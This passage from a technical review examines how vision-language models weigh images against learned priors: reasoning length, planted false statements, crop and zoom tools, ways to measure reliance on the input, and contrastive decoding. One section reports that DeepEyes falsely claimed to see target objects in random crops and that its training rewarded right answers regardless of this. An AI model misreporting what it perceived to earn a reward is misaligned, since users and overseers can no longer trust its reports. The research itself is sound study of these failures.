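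These results don't rule out the encoder as a cause of prior override. Veikherman and colleagues gave their classifier the object's location, while the model had to find it. Most of the errors they studied didn't involve a conflict with a strong prior. Encoders also capture colour, material and shape well. Li and colleagues deliberately chose similarly coarse properties, because earlier work had shown that encoders discard small objects and fine texture.

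A weak encoder doesn't always cause an error. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, reduced how much information each image vector drew from the rest of the picture. The language model could largely make up for the loss, but it can do so only with information that reaches it in some form.

Whether the encoder misses a detail or the model fails to use it therefore depends on the detail's size. For the colour of a large object, the evidence suggests that the model mainly fails to use what the encoder captured. For the rings on a distant car's logo, the encoder may not capture the detail at all. An extra leg is between these in size, and the evidence is mixed. More image tokens corrected the count for the five-legged wolf, which suggests that the encoder had missed the leg, but Li and colleagues' generator could redraw extra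 legs from vectors that the models failed to use, which suggests that the encoder had captured them.

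## Does longer reasoning bring a model back to its input?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model has encoded the fifth leg in a picture of a wolf but isn't using that information, writing out a check might help. After a sentence like "let me count the legs one by one", the next words depend more on the picture and less on what wolves usually look like. But the model also conditions on its own text, so writing "this is a normal wolf" makes "four legs" more probable.

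Long reasoning also tends to reduce the image's share of attention, because the attention weights at each step sum to one and the text keeps growing. If a model weighted every token equally, 1,000 image tokens would get 91% of the attention alongside a 100-token question, but only 20% after another 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The model doesn't necessarily use the image less, though, because the vectors at earlier text positions already carry information from it.

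### Reasoning length and perception

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on five perception benchmarks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the reasoning models had also had further training, often on maths, which may have weakened their perception.

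The researchers therefore varied the length of reasoning within the same model in three ways. They capped the number of reasoning tokens, or made the model continue past its stopping point by adding "Wait". They also averaged the model's activations over long and over short pieces of reasoning, took the difference *d*, and added a multiple of it to the activations *h* at each layer:

h′ = h + αd

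A positive α makes the reasoning longer and a negative one makes it shorter.

On both perception and reasoning tasks, accuracy generally rose with reasoning length and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths on perception tasks than on maths tasks. An empty reasoning block gave worse results than normal reasoning on both, so removing the reasoning is not a good remedy for a model trained to reason. The reasoning was short by current standards, at up to 300 tokens for perception tasks and 600 for reasoning tasks, so the pattern may differ for models that write thousands of tokens.

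Because the best length differs between tasks, Liu and colleagues propose a score that covers several lengths, called RH-AUC. At each length, they measure accuracy on reasoning (R) and on perception (H), and rescale both to run from 0 to 1. They then sort the results by R and calculate the area under the curve:

RH-AUC = Σ (Rᵢ₊₁ − Rᵢ) × (Hᵢ₊₁ + Hᵢ) / 2

Suppose a model's reasoning scores at three lengths are 0, 0.5 and 1. If its perception scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, the area is 0.65. If they are 1, 0.2 and 0, the area is 0.35, because most of the drop in perception comes with the first gain in reasoning.

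Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63, and the best one wrote the shortest reasoning. But the score is a poor way to rank models, because Ocean-R1-3B (0.53) and ThinkLite-VL-7B (0.52) scored almost the same even though ThinkLite was more accurate by 10.5 points on perception and 4.8 points on reasoning.

### Removing the image and showing it again

If a model keeps using the image as it reasons, removing the image partway through should lower its accuracy. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, using QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, on maths problems with pictures. They first excluded the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from the text alone. They then interrupted its reasoning at one of eight points, removed the image and let it finish.

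Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but removing it at the midpoint of the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%. The researchers call this visual forgetting, but that term may be too strong, because a model that has already written down the lengths and angles in a diagram no longer needs the diagram. But if these early notes are wrong, the later reasoning is unlikely to correct them.

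One remedy is to show the model a compressed copy of the image again halfway through its reasoning, with a sentence such as "Let me see the image again". When Qwen2-VL-7B was trained on reasoning with this second look and given it again at test time, its average accuracy on three maths benchmarks rose from 33.9% to 43.2%. Training on similar reasoning without the second look reached 38.3%, so the second look accounts for about half of the gain. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) also improved reasoning by inserting either the image or a sentence like "I have to look back" at intervals.

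Models often write unprompted that they will check the image again, but this doesn't mean they do. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one image, then replaced it with a very similar one that had a different answer. They added "Wait, let me check the image again" to the reasoning and let the model continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 88.8% under ordinary conditions to 34.1%. The Instruct version, which isn't trained for long reasoning, fell less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. Accuracy was lower when more of the earlier reasoning was kept.

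When the request to check came from the user in a new message, the thinking model's accuracy recovered to 85.4%. All the old reasoning was still in the context, so its length alone can't explain the failure.

The test is harsh because images don't normally change while a model is answering, so relying on an earlier reading is usually reasonable. It is still good evidence that when a model writes "let me check the image", it often doesn't check effectively. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) studies a more ordinary conflict, in which the image stays the same but the model writes contradictory clues about it.

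### Planting a false statement in the reasoning

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, also kept the image the same, but began the model's reasoning with a false sentence about it, such as "The walls of the bathroom are blue." They tested ten open reasoning models on 3,000 questions about photographs, charts and maths problems shown as images. For each model, they included only questions it answered correctly both without an added sentence and with a true one. They classed a model as adopting the false statement if it gave the answer the statement implied, and as recovering if it gave the right answer.

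| Questions | Correct after a neutral sentence | Recovered after a false one | Adopted the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 94.3% | 49.8% | 46.0% |
| Charts | 96.0% | 69.1% | 19.8% |
| Maths problems | 93.6% | 77.6% | 14.3% |

Even on photograph questions where models had given the right answer a probability above 99%, they recovered in only 47.5% of cases. To reverse odds of 99 to 1, a model must give the false sentence a weight of more than 99 to 1 in the other direction. But the models answered only about 82% of the photograph questions correctly without help, so they should give one of their own claims about such a photograph a weight of perhaps 4 or 5 to 1. This rough comparison suggests that they give their own text far too much weight.

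The models recovered in 86% of cases when a written description replaced the photograph, up from 50%. This may be partly because the description states the fact outright, as the passages in Barua and colleagues' tests do.

Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of the photograph questions, but ERNIE-4.5-VL recovered on only 16%. Adding "Looking at the image" to the false sentence lowered recovery on photographs in all ten models. Moving the sentence into the user's prompt raised recovery from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL-A3B but lowered it from 84% to 37% for Gemma. A model's tendency to rely on its own reasoning therefore seems to be separate from its tendency to defer to the user.

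Low attention to the image doesn't explain most of these errors. In nine of twelve comparisons, the models attended to the image about as much when they adopted the false statement as when they recovered. Doubling the attention weights on the image changed recovery by −2.7 to +4.7 points in two models. But in Shi and colleagues' test, the same change raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 36.6% to 54.8%. The results may differ because Shi and colleagues' model had to take in a new image, while Lyu and colleagues' models had the right image from the start.

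Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false statement raised recovery on photographs by 2 to 15 points. But it also led models to change correct answers after true statements. On charts, Qwen3.6-35B kept its correct answer in only 79.6% of these cases. Training on examples that corrected the false statement worked better, raising InternVL3.5-8B's overall recovery from 61.1% to 88.4%. Similar training on true statements raised it to only 69.6%.

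The 46.0% doesn't measure how often models mislead themselves in normal use, because the researchers planted errors about things the models could see clearly. A model's own early errors are more likely to concern things it can't see clearly.

### Cropping, zooming and running code

Some models can crop and enlarge part of the image while they reason. This gives them new image tokens, which could supply the detail missing in the five-legged wolf case. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open models benefit from the crops they request. They compared accuracy with and without the tools, then replaced every crop with a random part of the same image. The table gives results for five of the models on V\*, a benchmark about small objects in large photographs.

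| Model | Without tools | With tools | With random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |

The contents of the crops made almost no difference to DeepEyes's accuracy. Accuracy fell steeply for Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3, which is partly a good sign, because these models often detected that the crop was wrong and requested another. They reached the request limit in 59% and 85% of runs, respectively. When the researchers made the models answer at that point, accuracy was still well below normal.

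Wang and colleagues classed 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs on V\* as effective tool use, and these runs more than accounted for the model's net gain of 6.9 points. In another 70.7%, the crops had almost no effect or the model was nearly certain of the right answer before its first crop. Zooming in after the answer is clear wastes computation, but it isn't a case of a learned prior overriding the image.

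The models' descriptions of their crops can be badly wrong. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepEyes random crops that didn't contain the target object, and it reported the object in 98.8% of them. CodeV, another zooming model, failed to acknowledge the object in 87.9% of crops centred on it.

When the researchers repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V\* without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but its rate of false claims about crops rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that many training questions didn't require zooming, so a model could earn the reward for a right answer regardless of how it interpreted the crop. They then trained a model on questions where the correct crop improved its accuracy. In 94.5% of cases, it correctly judged whether the object was in the crop, and its accuracy on V\* was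 90.1%, compared with 78.5% for the starting model.

A model can also write a program that calculates the answer from the pixel values. In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026), the model then only has to copy the program's output. This leaves less room for the prior to influence the last step, but the program can still contain a wrong assumption about what to count.

Most of this evidence concerns details that are hard to see, not details that contradict expectation. Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind more directly and found that crops of altered images helped only some models. However, the researchers chose the crops, so the tests don't show whether a model would zoom in on the odd detail by itself. It may not do so if its prior already favors an answer such as "four legs".

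### When does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning helps most when the model can read the input correctly and the hard part is working out what follows from it. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with written reasoning in 14 models. On average, reasoning raised performance by 6.1% in maths and 4.9% on questions about several images, but lowered it by 4.8% in counting and 4.6% in locating objects. *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) found a similar split in nine models. Thinking mode raised scores by 3.9 points on questions that combine several frames, but lowered them by 1.0 point on questions about the current view.

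Reasoning can also reduce reading errors when the evidence is clear. In *HalluWorld* (2026), extended thinking cut Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 3.7% to 1.7% on perceptual questions, which it could answer by reading the supplied context carefully. But its error rate rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on causal questions, where it had to work out what would happen, possibly because longer reasoning gives the model more chances to invent plausible intermediate steps.

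Longer reasoning helps slightly on conflict items. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested models on 554 altered images with mostly small counts, such as a rabbit with four ears. People got 97.5% right, while 16 models averaged 49.5% without reasoning. Thinking mode, with up to 16,384 output tokens, raised the accuracy of four of these models by 3.8 points on multiple-choice questions. A short instruction that warned of altered images and told the models to count only what they saw helped about as much, raising the average for all 16 by 4.3 points. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy eventually fell as reasoning got longer.

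More reasoning can't recover details that the encoder has lost. *You Only Think Once* (2026) examined small models that kept re-checking crowded labels and faint right-angle markers in maths diagrams without getting a clearer view of them. In 31.8% of its attempts, Qwen3.5-2B was still correcting itself when it reached its 32,000-token limit. When it did finish, it was right 62.2% of the time, better than when it answered directly, but the problems it finished were probably easier.

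## How can reliance on the input be measured?

A model relies on its input if a different input would have changed its output. A single answer can't show this. If a model is asked how many legs the animal in a picture has, the answer "four" may come from the picture or from what the model learned in training. Researchers therefore compare the model's behaviour under two or more conditions, or trace an answer back through the network. These methods measure different things and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

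### Removing the input

The simplest measure is the removal gap:

removal gap = accuracy with the input − accuracy in a blind run

It costs one extra run per question and works with any model, including closed ones that return only text.

The removal gap depends heavily on the questions, so gaps from different benchmarks are not comparable. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each of 540 images. Without the images, six small open models got only about 1% to 9% right, and their removal gaps ranged from 16 to 45 points. On POPE, where guessing gives 50%, a model that answers perfectly with the image and guesses without it has a gap of only 50 points.

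Blind scores can also correct misreadings of other results. Qwen3.5-9B answered 69.3% of the original questions about these images correctly, but only 42.0% of the questions that Gemini wrote from the image alone. The new questions were probably just harder, since human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's own answers to them. Singla and colleagues take such drops as a first sign that the new questions leave less room for textual shortcuts, but lost shortcuts can explain little of the drop because the six models got only 5% to 9% of the original questions right without the image.

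A gap of zero doesn't show that the model ignored the picture. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, point out that a model may use a picture but misread it, and so be wrong both with and without it. The gap can also be zero when the model is right both times, as can happen when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a photograph. Given a photograph of a dog and a caption about a cat, a good model uses the photograph to answer "no match", but it will probably give the same answer when the photograph is missing.

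### Two pictures for one question

A paired test asks the same question about two pictures that call for different answers, and gives credit only if the model answers correctly for both. Each item in *NaturalBench* (2024) has two photographs and two questions. Question accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for both photographs. Group accuracy is the share of items for which all four answers are right.

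| | Single answers | Question accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% |
| o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 39.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 14.8% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |

These scores also reveal how the models fail. If a model always picks one of the two possible answers, it gets one photograph right and one wrong whenever it repeats its answer. The share of questions where it gets both wrong is then

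both wrong = 1 + question accuracy − 2 × accuracy on single answers

GPT-4o gave the same answer to both photographs for about 34% of the questions, and LLaVA did so for about 59%. The models rarely gave each photograph the answer that was correct for the other; GPT-4o did this for about 1% of the questions.

A model that gives the same answer for both photographs may still be responding to the difference between them. *NaturalBench* also scored the models after adjusting the probability needed for a "yes" so that each model had to give different answers for the two photographs. GPT-4o's question accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, so it nearly always gave each answer a higher probability for the photograph where that answer was correct. Part of the rise comes from the adjustment itself, which raises the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 50%. The adjustment requires knowing which photographs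 form a pair, so it can't fix the problem in ordinary use.

The main drawback of a paired test is the work of building it. *NaturalBench* looked for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP confused, had ChatGPT write questions with different answers for the two photographs, and kept a question only if two annotators agreed on the answers.

### Changes in probability

A more sensitive measure compares the model's probabilities with and without the input. For a single token, it is the log-ratio

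log [p(token | input, text so far) / p(token | text so far)]

which is positive if the input made the token more probable. Averaging this over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probability with the input, gives the KL divergence that Zhang used to measure the effect of blurring.

*BTS* (2026) obtains the second set of probabilities by deleting the image tokens from the prompt, which adds one text-only pass per token. Computing a full KL divergence also requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Hong and Quan (2026) left out closed models in *To See or To Please* for this reason.

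*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) points out that measuring how much the input reduces a model's uncertainty misses cases where the input switches the model from one confident answer to another. If a model gives "parrot" a probability of 95% without the picture and "eagle" 95% with it, its uncertainty is the same both times, but the KL divergence between the two predictions is large.

In a long answer, the divergence is usually concentrated in a few tokens. Once the model has written "eagle", the next words follow largely from the text, so a low divergence there doesn't mean the image had no effect. Hong and Quan therefore average only the 30% of positions with the highest divergence. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) instead scales each token's divergence relative to the rest of the answer. This scaling helps find the words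 that depend most on the image, but it can't show whether the answer as a whole depends on the image.

The same approach works for text. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how much a passage changes a model's answer to a question about a person or place:

persuasion score = KL(p(answer | passage, question) ‖ p(answer | question))

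susceptibility score = average persuasion score over many passages

The persuasion score measures how much one passage changes the model's answer to a question, and the susceptibility score measures how easily passages in general change it. Du and colleagues define susceptibility as the mutual information between passage and answer. The average persuasion score equals this only if p(answer | question) is the model's average prediction over all the passages. Running the model without a passage may give a different distribution, which makes the average too high.

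The scores were tested on 122 kinds of question with Pythia, a family of open language models. The 6.9-billion-parameter model's answers were significantly less susceptible to context for real names than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open, and in 61 when they were yes/no. This fits the idea that a model's answers are harder to change when its prior is stronger.

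The persuasion score was less convincing. Passages whose answer the model repeated scored significantly higher than the others for 59% of open question types but only 34% of yes/no ones. One reason may be that the score measures how much a passage changes the model's answer probabilities, but not in which direction. A passage naming the wrong capital of Slovenia also gets a positive score if it makes the model more certain of Ljubljana. Du and colleagues also used only the first token of the answer, which can't distinguish answers that start with the same token.

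### When the measures disagree

Suppose a tester asks two models "Is there a chair in the picture?" about one picture with a chair and one without. Each model answers "yes" or "no", whichever it assigns the higher probability. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes", no picture | 90% | 45% |
| Probability of "yes", picture with a chair | 98% | 55% |
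| Probability of "yes", picture without a chair | 60% | 40% |
| Removal gap | 0 points | 50 points |
| Credit on the paired test | No | Yes |
| Average KL divergence | 0.181 | 0.013 |

Model A always answers "yes". It is right about one of the two pictures whether or not it sees them, so its removal gap is zero and it gets no paired credit. Model B answers "no" without a picture but is right about both when it sees them. Only Model B uses the pictures by the first two measures, but by the third, the pictures affect Model A about 14 times as much as Model B.

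The measures give different results because the first two count only changes in the answer. Without a picture, Model A's odds are 9 to 1 for "yes". The picture without a chair cuts these odds by a factor of 6, to 1.5 to 1, but "yes" is still the more likely answer. Model B's odds without a picture are close to even, so far weaker evidence is enough to change its answer.

KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of evidence. For Model A, the picture with a chair raises the odds of "yes" by a factor of 5.4, and the picture without one lowers them by a factor of 6. But the KL divergence is only 0.05 for the first picture and 0.31 for the second, because evidence that agrees with a strong prior can't raise the probability much further. The shift in log-odds better measures how much evidence the model took from each picture.

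Model B is more useful on these two pictures, but a little blur might make it fail. Model A would get both right if it answered "yes" only when its probability of "yes" was above, say, 80%. Real models can behave like Model A. When Lan and colleagues replaced the object in the question with another, the log-odds of "yes" fell, but the models often still answered "yes".

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

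Attribution methods take one prediction and calculate how much each part of the input contributed to it. Voita, Sennrich and Titov did this for translation in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, using a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the score of the chosen word and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides a unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same, so for every word

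source's share + share of the words already written = 1

In an English–French model, the source's share fell as the translation went on. It also fell when the researchers replaced the words already written with the start of an unrelated sentence, even when the replacement was only one token long. This second drop fits Wang and Sennrich's account of how a wrong start turns into a hallucination. Training the model on its own translations, which had reduced hallucinations in their work, raised the source's share. So did increasing the training data from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs.

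The exact shares depend on choices in the method. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions, because including negative ones gave patterns that looked unreasonable to them. Comparing models under the same rule is therefore more reliable than relying on any single percentage. A high source share also doesn't guarantee that the model used the source's content, since the marker at the end of the source sentence contributed much more than the average word.

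MM-SHAP divides the credit between image and text with Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share the winnings of a cooperative game. A token's Shapley value φ is the average change in the output when that token joins each possible set of the others. The image's share is then

image share = Σ|φ| over image tokens / Σ|φ| over all tokens

Suppose the input has only two parts, a question and a picture. The probability of "yes" is 50% with neither, 60% with the question alone, 50% with the picture alone and 90% with both. Adding the picture raises the probability by 0 points without the question and 30 points with it, an average of 15. Adding the question raises it by 10 points without the picture and 40 points with it, an average of 25. The picture's share is therefore 15 of the 40 points, or 37.5%. The question gets part of the credit for the picture's 30-point rise because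 the picture had no effect without it.

A large contribution from the text isn't the same as a strong prior, because the model has to read the question in any case and what it learned in training isn't an input token. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) found that text contributed more than the image in every task for four vision-language models with 7 billion parameters, but this doesn't show that the models neglected the image. The image's share was larger when the models explained their answers than when they gave them.

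MM-SHAP has the advantage of not depending on whether the answer is right, but it takes a lot of computation. Even the approximate version needs 2p + 1 runs for an input with p tokens, or about 81 runs for a short caption and a picture divided into a few large patches.

### Comparing the layers

With open models, researchers can also compare the internal activations with and without the image. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, measured the distance between the two at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer. From a certain layer onwards, the distance was clearly larger for questions where removing the image changed the model's answer. They call this layer the visual integration point, and average the distance from there to the last layer:

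total visual integration = (1 / number of layers from l\* to L) × Σ distance(with image, without image)

Here l\* is the integration point and L is the last layer. Long and colleagues found an integration point in all ten models they tested, on all six datasets. In three sizes of Gemma-3, it came about 60% of the way through the network. Vankadaru and DuTell located the crossover in Gemma-3-12B at 59% by copying activations between runs, so two quite different methods gave similar results.

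The score's correlation with correct answers was 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a benchmark of pictures that contradict expectation. The correlation was 0.15 for the same distance measured before the integration point, 0.30 for the divergence between output probabilities, and 0.09 for average attention to the image. The score's advantage over output divergence isn't general, since the two correlations were 0.57 and 0.56 for InternVL3-8B on ViLP.

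Accuracy is also only a rough measure of reliance. When Long and colleagues increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image, its integration score nearly quadrupled, from 0.038 to 0.144, but its accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%. Activations may differ between runs with and without a picture just because the picture is present, even if the model doesn't rely on it. Hong and Quan trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it had received a real picture or a black one. At the best layer in each of nine models, the classifiers were at least 99% accurate, yet some of these models nearly always made up an answer about the black picture.

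### Blank images, attention and one-sided tests

Measures based on removing the image assume that the model's output without it reflects the model's prior. But replacing the image with a black one may instead trigger a refusal, because a black image is itself an unusual input. In Hong and Quan's tests, the Qwen3-VL models refused to answer or pointed out the black image in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%. A refusal produces a large KL divergence because probability moves from an answer such as "two" to a sentence about the black image. The large divergence is therefore weak evidence of how the model used the real picture.

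Refusals are also hard to detect from probabilities. An earlier version of Hong and Quan's paper compared the probability of the model's own response with that of standard refusals like "The image is completely black." If the model's own response was more probable, they counted it as a made-up answer. But a model nearly always gives its own wording a higher probability than a fixed sentence, even when it is refusing, so the test counted many refusals as made-up answers. The researchers later classified the text of the response instead.

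Attention weights have these problems too. They show where the model gathers information, but not whether that information changes the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank note that attention can't show that a token made an answer less likely. A model may also attend strongly to an irrelevant part of the picture.

A picture can even strengthen the prior answer. Suppose a model is asked how many legs an animal has. Without a picture, it gives "four" 50%, "five" 1% and other numbers 49%. With a picture of a five-legged dog, it gives them 95%, 4% and 1%. The KL divergence is 0.63, twice the largest value in the chair example, but mainly because the model recognised a dog. The same problem affects attribution shares and distances between layers. It is better to compare the five-legged dog with a picture of the same dog with four legs, so that only the extra leg differs.

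A model can also score well by following a fixed rule if the correct answers all fit that rule. When Lan and colleagues swapped the objects, the right answer was always "no", so a model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score. So would a model that adds one leg to every animal, if every animal pictured has an extra leg. The speech recognisers that wrote less over silence but missed real phrases show that this problem occurs in practice. Tests should pair each altered input with an ordinary counterpart and give a model credit only for handling both.

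### A procedure for testers

1. Collect pairs of inputs that differ in one detail and have different correct answers, such as an ordinary dog and the same dog with a fifth leg. For speech, use two recordings that differ in one word. Check that people can tell them apart, and vary which answer is correct.

2. Ask each question with the input tokens removed, and note which answer the model prefers. Treat an item as a conflict item only if this is the prior answer.

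3. Run both inputs in each pair with the same neutral prompt. Report accuracy on ordinary and altered inputs, the share of pairs with both answers right, and the score from guessing. With 100 pairs, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

4. If the model's probabilities are available, calculate the log-odds between the two answers for both inputs. If they are not, repeat each question with random sampling switched on and count the answers.

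5. Repeat the blind run with a gray image and with an unrelated photograph. Count refusals separately from answers. If the conclusion changes with the kind of blank input, report all the results.

6. Blur the detail in question, then blur an equal area elsewhere. Apply the blur at the image size the model receives, since shrinking the picture can remove it. If only the first change affects the log-odds, the model is using the right part of the picture.

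7. Compare the log-odds with the answers. If the altered input shifts the log-odds towards the correct answer but the model still gives the prior answer, the evidence is reaching the output but is too weak to overcome the prior. If the log-odds hardly move, try an enlarged view of the detail. An improvement suggests that the model couldn't see it well enough. If nothing improves, attribution or a comparison of the layers can help to find where the evidence is lost.

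## Can the input be given more weight while the model is answering?

Developers can make a model rely more on its input without retraining it, by changing how it picks each word. The most studied method is contrastive decoding. It runs the model twice at every step, once with the true input and once with the input removed or damaged, and favours the tokens that the true input made more probable:

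score(token) = (1 + α) log p(token | input) − α log p(token | input removed)

Both probabilities also depend on the text so far. The number α sets the strength of the contrast, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities.

### Counting the evidence twice

Suppose a model is given a picture of a five-legged dog and assigns "four" a probability of 60% and "five" 40%. Without the picture, it assigns them 95% and 5%. With α = 1, an answer's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the picture, divided by its probability without it. That comes to 0.6²/0.95 = 0.38 for "four" and 0.4²/0.05 = 3.2 for "five", so the new probability of "five" is 89%.

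People often describe this as subtracting the prior, but the prior keeps its full weight. If the run without the picture gives the prior, and the evidence is the shift in log-odds that the picture causes, then

new log-odds = prior + (1 + α) × evidence

In the example, the picture favours "five" by 12.7 to 1. Counting that evidence twice raises the ratio to about 160 to 1, which outweighs the prior odds of 19 to 1 for "four".

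This is exactly the right correction for a model that gives the evidence half the weight it should. If a model already weighs the evidence properly, the same correction gives it too much weight. For example, if a shadow beside an ordinary dog favours "five" by 5 to 1, ordinary decoding gives "four" a probability of 79%, but the contrast with α = 1 gives "five" 57%. The formula is the same for both models, so somebody has to choose α by testing.

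Giving the picture more weight in this way can also favor a very improbable token. Suppose a nonsensical token has a probability of 0.001 with the picture and 0.000001 without it, while the sensible token has 0.999 with it and 0.999999 without it. With α = 1, the nonsensical token scores 0.001²/0.000001 = 1 and the sensible one scores about 0.998, so the nonsensical token ranks slightly higher.

Most methods therefore add a plausibility cutoff, which discards every token whose probability given the true input is less than a fraction β of the top token's. With the common setting β = 0.1, the nonsensical token falls far below the cutoff. But the cutoff restricts what the contrast can correct. If "four" and "five" are the only candidates, "five" is discarded whenever the model gives it a probability below about 9%.

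### Replacing the prior of a speech recogniser

Speech researchers were subtracting priors before vision-language models became common. A recogniser learns which words are common in the kind of speech it was trained on, and these expectations may be wrong elsewhere. One remedy, shallow fusion, adds the score of a language model trained on text from the new setting, but leaves the old prior in place.

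McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, also subtracted the old prior, which they estimated with a second language model:

score(text) = log p(text | audio) − a log p(text, old setting) + b log p(text, new setting)

The words "flour" and "flower" sound the same. If the old setting favours "flower" by 2 to 1 and the new one favours "flour" by 5 to 1, shallow fusion at full weight favours "flour" by only 2.5 to 1, because the old prior still counts. Subtracting the old prior gives the correct 5 to 1. With a and b both set to one, this formula replaces the old prior with the new one and leaves the weight of the evidence unchanged, whereas contrastive decoding increases that weight.

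McDermott and colleagues tested the method on a transducer, the type of recogniser with a small text-predicting network. They trained it on YouTube audio and applied it to voice searches, where the method consistently beat shallow fusion. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) points out that the method assumes speech sounds alike in the two settings. The second language model also only approximates what the recogniser has learned, since the two share no parameters. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) instead estimates the prior from the recogniser itself.

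### Contrasting with a missing document or another sentence

*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) applies the contrastive formula to text. Its method, context-aware decoding, compares the model's predictions with and without a supplied document. In one example, the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but LLaMA, which has older training data, answers that Argentina has won two.

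The table shows the share of correct answers before and after the change, with α = 1. The second column is for passages in which a name has been replaced, using Longpre and colleagues' method. The last column is for sayings that the model must finish with an unusual word, like "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

| Model | Ordinary passages | Passages with a replaced name | Sayings |
|---|---|---|---|
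| GPT-Neo 20B | 22.8% → 32.1% | 16.1% → 36.8% | 37.1% → 57.3% |
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8% → 34.0% | 9.6% → 37.7% | 25.8% → 50.6% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5% → 82.5% | 73.0% → 77.1% | 82.0% → 88.7% |

The two models without instruction training improved a lot, even on ordinary passages, so they had been giving documents too little weight in general. FLAN-T5, which had been trained on questions from this dataset, started much higher and lost 3 points on ordinary passages, as the formula predicts for a model that already uses its evidence well. Tao and Agrawal's *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to prevent losses where the document doesn't conflict with the model's prior knowledge.

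For summarisation, Shi and colleagues used a weaker contrast (α = 0.5). LLaMA 30B's score on an automatic test of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on one set of news articles and from 47.7 to 66.4 on another.

For translation, *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2023) favors output that is more probable given the true source sentence than given a random one. A stock sentence such as "Do not drive or use machines" should be about equally probable given either source, so the method strongly favors a real translation over it. A second version compares the requested target language with a wrong one, to discourage translations into the wrong language.

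### Contrasting with a noisy or missing picture

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, added random noise to the picture instead of removing the picture. They had found that noise strengthens the prior. As they added more of it to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the usual "yellow" and "green" became more probable. Their method, VCD, raised accuracy on POPE's yes/no questions about objects by up to 5.8 percentage points.

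*Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) introduces M3ID, which compares the model's predictions with and without the picture and favors tokens that the picture makes more likely. Models tend to invent more objects late in a caption, so M3ID strengthens this contrast as the text grows. With the paper's best setting, the contrast's weight, α, is about 0.2 at the tenth token, 1.7 at the fiftieth and 6.4 at the hundredth. M3ID skips the correction when the model gives one next token a high probability, which protects words like "of" that don't depend on the picture.

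M3ID cut the share of captions with an invented object from 17.5% to 13.8% for a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA. The captions also mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present, so the model didn't improve its score just by writing less. A decoding method from summarisation, using a contrast that doesn't increase as the text gets longer, cut the share only to 16.2%.

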